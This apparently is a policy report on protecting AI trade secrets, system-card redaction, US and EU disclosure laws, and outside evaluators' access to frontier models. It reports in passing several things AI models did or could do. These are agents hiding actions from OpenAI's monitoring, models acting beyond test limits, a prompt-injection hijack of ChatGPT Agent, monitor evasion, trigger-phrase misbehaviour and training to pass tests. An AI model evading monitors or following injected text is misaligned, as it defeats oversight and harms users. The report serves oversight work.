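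An inspector could check a developer's security without publishing details that would help thieves. In a study of security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, RAND found that verification and enforcement were essential to getting companies to comply. AI developers' voluntary policies include little verification or enforcement.

### What trade secret law requires

Security measures also have a legal purpose. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects a valuable secret only if others can't readily discover it by proper means and its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to guard it. Courts consider the circumstances and don't require the measures to be perfect. NDAs, passwords, confidentiality labels, restricted access and exit interviews all help. A developer that described its method to a partner with no duty to keep it confidential could lose protection altogether,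 even if its servers were secure.

The Act gives even a careful owner only limited protection. It allows independent discovery and reverse engineering, which means working out how a product functions by studying it. The law may deter an employee from taking files to a new job, and a court can order a company that received stolen files to stop using them. But once a method is public, a court can't make it secret again, and the owner can usually only seek money from the people who leaked it or knowingly exploited the theft.

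The law protects poorly against distillation, because the copier learns from answers that the developer sold. Developers therefore usually forbid distillation in their terms of service. But those terms bind the customer who accepted them, and that customer may have used a false name or may live in a country where suing is impractical.

### What security costs

Secrecy slows research most when the secret is a method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect little disruption at levels 1 and 2 and noticeable disruption at level 3. Level 4 would restrict remote work and foreign travel and ban AI coding assistants that run on outside machines. At level 5, staff might have to live on site, and nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from several projects, which these rules would prevent.

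Weights are easier to protect without stopping work. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people who can access them to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. With better software, hundreds of researchers can run experiments on a model without being able to copy it.

Security can also reduce outside testing. Each outside tester could leak secrets, so a security team that is held responsible only for leaks has a reason to refuse them all. The developer then loses the people most likely to find flaws that its own staff missed. Lending testers a secured computer costs more than turning them away, but it reduces the risk of a leak while still letting them do their work.

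The effect on internal dissent is harder to measure. Level 4 includes surveillance of staff, reviews of what they publish, and "canary traps", which are slightly different versions of a document that show who leaked it. These measures catch whistleblowers as easily as spies. An employee who knows that the company records every file she opens might not gather evidence that managers ignored a dangerous test result, and strict compartments may stop her from seeing the result. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include protection for whistleblowers from level 2 upwards, but a company could easily adopt the surveillance and neglect this protection.

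The expense of shielded rooms is easiest to justify for the weights of a model that could do serious harm, since a thief could use the weights immediately. It rarely makes sense to spend two years building such rooms to protect a training trick that rivals will probably find within six months.

### Eight holders

Suppose eight organisations hold a description of a training method: the developer, two cloud hosts, a data contractor, a testing firm, a business partner, a law firm and a start-up founded by a former employee. If each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it in any given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98<sup>8</sup>, or about 15%. Over five years, that chance rises to about 55%.

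The best way to reduce the chance of a leak depends on how evenly the risk is spread among the holders. The table compares a case in which each of the eight holders has a 2% chance of leaking the secret with one in which the contractor has a 9% chance and the other seven have 1% each, which keeps the average at 2%.

| Change | All eight at 2% | Contractor at 9%, others at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9% | 15.2% |
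| Halve the worst risk (or any one, if equal) | 14.1% | 11.0% |
| Remove four holders, keeping the contractor | 7.8% | 11.7% |
| Remove the contractor | 13.2% | 6.8% |

Making one holder safer reduces the overall risk very little when all holders are equally risky. When the risks are unequal, halving the contractor's risk reduces the overall risk slightly more than removing four of the safer holders.

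This assumes that the developer knows which holder is most likely to leak the secret. If it has to choose at random among holders with unequal risks, halving one holder's risk leaves an average 14.3% chance of a leak, while removing four holders leaves 7.8%. A developer that can't inspect its suppliers should therefore focus on using fewer of them.

The calculation also assumes that leaks happen independently. If all eight holders use the same login provider, and a break-in there would expose every copy, the provider is in effect a ninth holder. If its risk is also 2%, the total in the equal case rises to 16.6%, and removing one of the eight wouldn't reduce the risk from the provider. If instead all eight would leak together or not at all, the chance of a leak falls to 2%, but removing seven of them wouldn't lower it further.

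The assumption also fails for determined attackers, because they choose their targets. If the developer makes the contractor safer, a spy agency can target the law firm instead, raising the firm's risk above 1%. The 11% figure is reasonable for careless mistakes, which don't become more likely at one organisation when another improves its security, but it is too optimistic for an attacker who wants this particular method.

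## Reporting to the public while protecting trade secrets

A developer that guards its secrets still has to explain to outsiders why its models are safe enough to release. Developers usually do this in a system card, a public report released with the model that covers its capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. The people who write it work from internal files that often contain trade secrets, dangerous details and embarrassing results on the same page.

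### Preparing the report

People writing a system card should start with its claims. Most system cards depend on a handful of them, such as the claim that the model gives amateurs no serious help with biological weapons. For each claim, they should note what result would have shown it to be false. If they can't think of one, the claim is too vague to publish.

Next, developers attach the evidence. A test score means little unless readers know which version of the model the developer tested, whether the safeguards were on, how many attempts the model had, and how well people do on the same test. Readers also need to know who ran the test, because a developer's own staff may have stopped testing once they had a reassuring answer.

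Someone outside the team then marks the passages that can't be public and gives a specific reason for each, such as a trade secret or a risk that attackers would reuse the information. The manager responsible for a failed test shouldn't make this decision. Replacing a detail with a range or a summary is often enough. For example, a developer can disclose that training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations without revealing the exact figure to rivals.

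Each redaction needs a note that gives readers more than the word "confidential". For example, a developer might explain that it removed two paragraphs on how a tester got past a safeguard because attackers could repeat the method. It might add that it will restore the text once the flaw is fixed, and name a regulator that already has it.

The developer keeps the full version, along with a list of the people entitled to see it and an index that links every redaction to the original text. Before publication, someone who hasn't read the full version should read the public one and check that each claim still follows from the evidence left in it. If a claim no longer follows, the developer can restore some of the evidence, name an outsider who has checked the withheld evidence, or weaken the claim.

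### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting later fine-tuning. Developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million are "large" frontier developers and have most of the bill's duties.

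New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same definitions. According to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), follows California's closely, with a few important differences.

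The EU AI Act covers many more developers. Anyone who puts a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model on the European market has to document it and publish a summary of its training content. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out in detail how these developers can comply, but they may show compliance in some other way, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

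| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers; most duties apply only to large ones | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state; academic research at its universities is exempt | All providers of general-purpose models; the Code's safety chapter covers only those with systemic risk |
| What must be public | A framework for managing catastrophic risk; a report with each new model | The same | A summary of training content; under the Code, summaries of the safety framework and Model Report where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
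| What goes only to an authority | Summaries of assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months, to the Office of Emergency Services | The same, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | The full Model Report, and further technical documents on request, to the AI Office |
| How the authority must guard it | Access only for staff with a specific need to know; exempt from public records requests | Access only for authorised staff; exempt from public records requests | Protect trade secrets, secure the data, and delete it once it is no longer needed |
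| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

All three also require developers to report serious incidents to an authority, with different deadlines.

The public report that California requires can contain very little. A smaller frontier developer only has to provide basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A large one must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card with all this information satisfies the law. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how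 they manage catastrophic risks.

The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. It covers only a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must result from a model giving expert help with certain weapons, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A developer can therefore leave biased hiring advice or privacy leaks out of the report.

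SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Only large developers face the $1 million fine, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just big enough to count as large.

New York may eventually require more than California. Its RAISE Act requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while California requires only a description of the developer's approach. The office that administers the RAISE Act can also consider adding requirements for what developers publish or report, so it could set the standards that California's law lacks.

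### Who can see behind a redaction

Under both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a developer may redact information only when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. Both laws require the developer to describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects, and to keep the unredacted information for five years.

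But no official routinely checks the redactions. Neither law requires the developer to hand over the unredacted report or names anyone who may inspect it during those five years. A state attorney general could presumably demand it in a lawsuit, but would first need some reason to suspect the developer of hiding something.

The European arrangement is almost the reverse. A developer that signs the Code must give the AI Office its full Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. If the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit the report up to 15 business days late, as long as it provides an interim version without delay. In the report, the developer must justify accepting the risks, state the conditions under which that justification would fail, and include all test results relevant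 to systemic risk. It must also describe its plans for improving the model over the next six months, which is information rivals would want.

The public gets a summary, from which the developer may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards if published. The Code doesn't require the developer to explain these redactions, although the EU's AI Office can read the whole report. Americans have a right to a reason for each redaction. A developer that operates in both places could combine the two approaches with almost no extra work by explaining each redaction and adding that the AI Office holds the full text.

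Contracts with other companies complicate redaction. Martinez, in a law review post on SB 53, notes that developers often license confidential information under NDAs from the third parties that help them develop and evaluate models. The redaction rule protects "the frontier developer's trade secrets" and doesn't mention anyone else's. A developer might argue that trade secret law obliges it to protect a supplier's secret, but a promise in an NDA is not in itself a permitted reason to redact. A developer is safer if each contract allows it to make any disclosure the law requires. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal government contract.

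Martinez also points out that the rule applies only to published documents. It gives the developer no right to redact the summaries of internal risk it sends to the state. This may not matter much in practice, because the developer writes the summary and can leave the sensitive parts out.

Small differences in wording affect what happens to those summaries after developers submit them. New York's office may pass them to other government bodies. The California Legislature listed the reports that officials may forward, and the summaries aren't among them. New York's law also appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts the assessments required by section 1421 from public records requests, but the requirement to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended, but developers might want the reference corrected before they send their most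 sensitive safety findings.

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires officials to request only strictly necessary data and to protect trade secrets. Developers still have to trust the AI Office to keep its computers secure, since a thief who broke into them could find several rivals' full reports in one place.

### What companies have published

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 indicators. According to Wang and colleagues, these cover the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and its use in society. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40 in December 2025.

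The rise and sharp fall in these figures are partly due to changes in the researchers' method. For the first edition they searched public documents themselves. For the second they asked developers to submit reports, and many disclosed things they had never published before, which helped raise the scores. For the third they rewrote many of the indicators, making the questions harder, and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. Both changes helped lower the scores. Comparisons within one edition are more reliable. In 2025 IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. A company can therefore answer nearly all the questions, though IBM publishes the weights of its main models and has less to hide than most.

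Wang and colleagues borrowed the index's approach to study White House commitments, which covered much more than weight security. They divided the 16 companies' eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, and a company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team settled any disagreements.

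The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The two scorers initially agreed 76% of the time, which is only moderately impressive, because they would have agreed about half the time if they had given out points at random at about the rate in the final scores. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments. For example, it is hard to say what would show that a company had kept its promise to advance privacy.

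Companies scored highest when disclosure helped them sell or when a promise hardly applied to them. All 16 reported their models' capabilities. The average score for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92%, but half the companies made no models that generate them and earned the points automatically.

The scores for sharing information show that a formal promise to share can lead to little disclosure. Every company belonged to a body through which it could share information, but only seven got credit for belonging to one that disclosed information about risks. Nine shared information with other companies. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a US government institute test their models.

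The study also gives two different averages for weight security, 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results section. The 17% figure is correct. Of the 16 companies, 11 scored zero on the three indicators and the best three met two each, so the other two must have met one each. That makes 8 points out of 48, or 17%. Readers can find the mistake only because the researchers published the scores behind the average.

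The frameworks that SB 53 requires large developers to publish also tend to be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

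Low scores are unsurprising when a young industry is measured against aviation. Like Wang and colleagues, the researchers also judged only what companies wrote down. The gap between 18% and 54% is harder to excuse, because it compares AI companies with one another. The gap was widest for governance, where the median was 20% and a company that copied the best practices would have scored 75%. For example, seven of the 12 companies scored zero on the role of internal audit.

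Much of the trouble comes from vague wording. Most frameworks say that the company "may consider" a major step such as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate", and define thresholds with words like "severe" that nobody can measure. Under several frameworks, the company judges a risk by comparison with what competitors are doing. Some companies weakened their commitments in revisions without explaining why, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the changes were sensible.

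SB 53 could encourage large developers to write vaguer frameworks that promise very little, because a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework but no standard governs how specific the framework must be. The law does require a developer that materially changes its framework to publish a justification within 30 days, which at least gives outsiders the explanation that Stelling and colleagues often couldn't find.

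### A long report with an uncheckable claim

Suppose a developer claims in a 150-page system card that its model's safeguards stop amateurs from getting serious help with biological weapons. Sixty pages cover coding and translation, and another twenty give scores on biology quizzes. Only one paragraph addresses the claim, and it says that expert testers found no way past the safeguards.

Readers can't check this because they don't know what the company counts as serious help, how skilled the testers were, how long they tried, or how many attempts they made. The number of attempts matters a great deal. If ten independent attempts all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% level of confidence, whereas if 300 all failed, it is unlikely to be more than 1%. Adding "in 300 attempts" would help readers judge the claim more than the sixty pages on coding and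 translation do.

The quizzes also do little to support the claim about the safeguards, because they measure what the model knows rather than what the safeguards hold back. To connect the quiz results to the claim, the card would have to report how the model performs with its safeguards off and how much an amateur could achieve with an ordinary search engine.

The AI Office would be in a better position, because the European Commission requires the full Model Report to explain how the developer ran and scored each test and how hard it tried to draw out the model's abilities. The report must also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five samples will probably miss rare problems. If 2% of the model's answers were dangerous, there would be a 90% chance that none of the five was, and the Office would need about 150 samples to have a 95% chance of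 seeing at least one dangerous answer. The Code lets the Office ask for more samples, and it should do so for the most dangerous subjects.

### Models that only the developer uses

A developer can use its most capable model for months without having to publish a report on it. California's SB 53 requires the report when a developer makes a model available to others, unless the access is mainly for testing. If only employees use the model, the state receives a confidential summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from that use, and the public sees only the developer's general framework.

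*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes what developers should reveal about the models they use internally. It covers any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as writing training code, producing training data or testing other models, even if customers can use it too. A faulty or compromised model in this position could insert weaknesses into code or spoil the training data of its successors.

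Charnock and colleagues divide the information into four categories. The first, capabilities, covers how the internal model differs from the public ones, how it scores on tests of AI research skill, and how much of the company's internal computing it uses. Disclosing this could reveal a new model to rivals long before its release. If rivals learned that a company had moved much of its computing power to automated research, they might do the same. Charnock and colleagues would therefore tell regulators first about how the models are related, and the public after a short delay. They would publish computing figures only in summary, or give them to outsiders under an NDA.

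The second category is usage. The public would learn the kinds of task the model performs, how long it works without human direction, and what share of its changes to the training system an expert reviews. This could reveal a profitable way of working, or attract criticism that the model has too much freedom. Broad descriptions avoid most of the commercial harm, and companies already give some. OpenAI, for example, has said that its researchers used its coding tool Codex to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions.

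For safety measures, the third category, Charnock and colleagues separate training that shapes a model's behaviour from safeguards that catch particular violations. A company can usually describe the training without exposing a specific weakness. Knowing the exact design of a monitoring system, however, could help an attacker or a misbehaving model evade it, so those details belong in a secure document for trusted outsiders.

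The last category is governance, including who may use the model, which uses are forbidden, and what staff do when it behaves badly. The main risk of disclosing this information is embarrassment. A company that has to publish what it finds may look less hard for problems, and one with mediocre rules may point to a rival whose rules are worse. Charnock and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers could keep their findings confidential, which might make companies more willing to cooperate. But confidentiality would also protect a company's reputation when the findings ought to damage it. A reviewer could reasonably keep the details secret but should remain free to publish an overall verdict.

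If a company won't disclose everything, Charnock and colleagues would prioritise four disclosures: which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, how the internal model's abilities differ from those of public models, what safeguards the company uses, and what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews. They want a new report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. When little has changed, the company could mostly reaffirm the previous report.

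Outsiders may be unable to verify what developers report to the public. The view that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could later be used against them, is too optimistic. A developer with poor monitoring has the most to gain from a vague report, and the largest fine it faces under SB 53 is small compared with the value of an early launch. Giving outside testers access, as several companies have done for their internal models, is a better check.

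### Sorting ten items

Suppose a large developer is about to release a model in California and Europe. It has signed the Code, and its draft system card contains the ten items below.

| Item | Who should see it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold for unacceptable risk, and why the model falls below it | Public | This is the main claim, and readers can't judge the rest without it |
| Hacking scores, with the number of attempts and the tools allowed | Public | Defenders can prepare, and the scores don't explain how to attack anything |
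| The fact that outside testers got past the safeguards in 3 of 200 attempts | Public | It is embarrassing but helps attackers very little |
| The methods the testers used in those 3 attempts | Authority only, until the developer fixes the flaw | Attackers could copy them |
| Questions and sample answers from the biological weapons test | Authority only | The answers could be dangerous, but someone has to check the scoring |
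| The kinds of work the model does inside the company, and how long it works alone | Public | A broad description gives rivals little |
| The share of computing power devoted to automated AI research | Authority only | Publishing it could speed up a race between developers |
| A summary of a new design that cuts training costs by a third | Authority only | It is a trade secret, but regulators need to know that capable models are getting cheaper |
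| The code and settings for that design | Internal | Officials can assess the risk without them |
| Network maps and access rules for the stored weights | Internal | They would help a thief, and an inspector can examine them on site |

The third item, the failure rate of 1.5%, would probably cause the longest argument. Without it, the card would give a misleading impression of the safeguards. It reveals no method of training or attack, though a lawyer may still call it commercially sensitive. If managers worry that the public will misunderstand it, they can add a sentence on what the testers obtained in those three attempts.

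"Authority only" mostly means the AI Office here. The summary of the cheaper design is the kind of information that signatories to the Code are expected to include in a Model Report, and the Office can request a more detailed description of the model's architecture. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to send that summary, the testers' methods or the weapons test to any California official. A developer that hadn't signed the Code could offer this material to a government testing institute instead.

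The developer should also read the public items together, because two figures that are harmless separately can reveal a secret in combination. If the card included the computing power used for training, and a footnote included how much the old design would have needed, anyone could calculate the one-third saving.

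## Giving outside testers confidential access

Some of the evidence behind a system card is too sensitive to publish, but a developer can let an outside tester examine it in confidence and publish a verdict. The two sides agree on a claim to check and sign a contract. The tester then writes a report, and the developer usually checks the draft for secrets before publication.

In October 2025 METR, a non-profit that measures dangerous abilities in AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR (2025) read an unredacted internal review of the report by Anthropic staff, along with samples of the data behind earlier tests. It also asked Anthropic to confirm several assumptions it expected its verdict to depend on. METR couldn't publish the answers, so readers could see its opinion but not all the grounds for it. The value of such an opinion depends largely on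 what the tester could see and whether it was free to disagree.

### How much the tester can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access by what the tester can reach. With black-box access, a tester sends questions and reads the answers, much as a customer does. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access provides the weights, the values the model calculates while it answers, and the ability to fine-tune the model. Outside-the-box access covers the records around the model, including code, training data and the results of internal tests.

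Casper and colleagues argue that testers who can only question a model learn too little about how it responds to inputs nobody has tried. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it reads a particular three-word phrase. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words there are 8 trillion such phrases, and a tester who tried a million a day would need about 22,000 years to try them all. A tester with the weights can calculate how small changes to an input would alter the output, and use this to search for inputs that cause misbehaviour. She might still miss the phrase, but she has a better chance than if she guessed. She can also fine-tune the model to see whether it has a dangerous skill that it normally doesn't show.

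A developer that knows the test questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. *Position* (2025) therefore explores using encryption and special hardware to protect both the tester's questions and the developer's model.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because it lets auditors see how the system behaves in practice, works on any type of model, and exposes the developer to less risk than deeper access. These arguments are compatible with Casper's, since black-box testing can prove that a fault exists but gives only weak evidence that there is none, even after a thousand good answers.

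Besides secure rooms, Casper and colleagues suggest legal agreements like those in other audited industries, and "de facto white-box" access, in which testers can run any analysis on the model through a service but can't copy the weights. When they wrote, the publicly known voluntary outside audits of the leading closed models had mostly been black-box. Testers have since had more access. For its June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) worked through a service but also received a "railfree" version of the model, the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk.

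| Access | What the tester can check | What she can miss | Main risk to the developer | Recent example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Whether the model gives dangerous answers or can do a dangerous task | Rare failures, and their causes | Someone copies the model's outputs | METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, with some extras |
| Weights and internal records | Hidden skills, and whether the company's own tests were sound | Anything the company didn't write down or hand over | Theft of the weights or training methods | METR's 2025 review of Anthropic, which covered records |
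| Employee-level | Also whether staff follow the company's safety rules | Whatever the contract puts off limits | A tester takes ideas to a rival | METR's team at Anthropic, since October 2026 |

Sometimes it makes sense to review a test instead of repeating it. OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight gpt-oss models to see how dangerous they could become, which was expensive. It asked outsiders to spend several weeks reviewing its method and results, then recorded which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others. A review costs less than a second test, but the reviewers have to trust that the developer ran the first one as it claims.

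### What the contract has to settle

The contract should start the testing period only once the tester's access works, because testers can easily lose the first week to missing passwords and broken software. The period should also end early enough for the developer to change the release if the results are bad. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who looked into OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face had only six days on site.

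A tester also holds secrets while it works. METR (2026) says it reviews its staff's access periodically, escalates security alerts left unresolved for 12 hours, and tests its defences at least once a year. A developer may want the tester to delete everything at the end. That reduces the risk of a leak, but it leaves the tester with no evidence to defend a finding the developer later disputes. The two parties could instead agree to keep an encrypted copy for a fixed period.

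The contract should also say who checks that the test environment is sealed. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testers had found its models acting beyond the intended limits of their tests.

Developers worry that a tester will carry secrets to a competitor. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, reports that the measures under discussion in October 2026 included having company staff watch outside evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The ban is easier to justify than constant observation, because employees are less likely to admit a problem to an evaluator while a colleague is listening.

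Publication terms are usually the hardest to agree on. Reuters saw a contract that could bar a testing firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. For the GPT-5.6 Sol test, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's text. METR had obtained better terms earlier in 2026 for a review of several developers. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR sent the developers a draft a week before publication as notice, not for approval. A security team may have good reason to check a draft, but a communications team's job is to protect the company's reputation.

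A developer can more easily abuse a right to strike out secrets if the tester can't discuss what it removed. In March 2026 METR (2026) compared the public and unredacted versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and publicly assessed how much Anthropic had cut and whether its reasons were sound. METR didn't have this freedom in a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. It and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI's devices. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and the testers couldn't disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

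The pilot still showed the value of deep access. The testers used internal code and documents to find a flaw that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the testers hadn't verified this. A contract should give testers the right to return and check the fixes.

Finally, the contract needs a procedure for reporting grave dangers. An ordinary confidentiality clause could stop a tester from warning the government that a model about to go on sale can help someone make a pathogen. The tester should be able to reach a named executive at any hour, and to tell a named public authority if the executive doesn't act within a day or two. The authority can keep the details confidential, so this exception need not reveal them to attackers.

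### Government testers

In 2024, OpenAI promised the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next leading model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. OpenAI now has voluntary agreements with that institute's successor, CAISI, and with the UK's AISI. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies about safety, that outside testers had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the candidates for release. Early versions give testers more time, but the results may not hold for the finished model. The US institute tested o3's skills in hacking and biology, and the UK institute also tested chemistry.

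In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites for its user, under one of these agreements and found two new security flaws. CAISI first thought attackers couldn't use the flaws, but it then combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent through text it reads, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI chose to publish this account. A government tester that relies on companies to volunteer their models may find it awkward to publish an account those companies dislike.

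The federal review that the Trump administration ordered in June 2026 is also voluntary. But when Anthropic promised earlier access that month, the export controls on Fable 5 were still in force.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to bring embedded evaluators into Anthropic, meaning outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. He said they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised to bring in embedded evaluators. But according to sources cited by Reuters in The Indian Express, both companies were seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its talks, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over whole reports.

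Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic's staff may share information with the six as they would with colleagues, except for customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. METR has to prevent its other staff from finding out what the six learn, including staff who work with Anthropic on different projects.

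Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Only METR has these terms. Anthropic plans two lower tiers, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

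OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, on terms that vary a good deal:

| Evaluator | Task | Notable limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed; the two sides haven't settled the scope of a second one |
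| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Monitoring training by studying the model's internal workings | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Apollo's terms with OpenAI protect some findings but make others hard to publish. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions weaken its report. But Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee says managers ignored a warning that nobody wrote down, Apollo may only be able to report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

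The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's promise. He points out that the assessments are short and that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reaches a similar conclusion. Both are right that the contracts fall short of the pledge. OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase, so later contracts could narrow the gap.

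### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence commits more companies to outside review but gives less detail. President Trump signed it on 29 September with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promised to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", and have a board committee oversee the results, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

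The Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". In WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the computer scientist Robin Jia doubts that the public should put so much faith in self-policing. The Accord also gives no clear instructions for the audits, as RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* notes.

On 3 December, the companies agreed with officials to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, so an auditor could start work a month before the company has standards to audit. The companies will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by 31 January, according to CNA (2026).

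OpenAI says its four November agreements support its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company could presumably meet the Accord's terms with a much weaker contract, since none of the four promises guarantees the auditor a right to publish.

### Rivals as testers

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's public models. Each ran its own tests, with some of the models' safeguards relaxed. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models overall, but saw worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when users asked for harmful help. OpenAI found that Claude 4 models were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's, but weaker at resisting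 jailbreaks.

Anthropic's Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions when unsure, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered far more and made up facts more often, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*.

A rival company has the skill to find flaws in a model and little reason to overlook them, although two companies that test each other might both hold back. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, Anthropic commented favourably on OpenAI's o3, which is weak evidence that rivals can test fairly. But the exercise covered only public models, so it gave no warning of flaws in unreleased ones.

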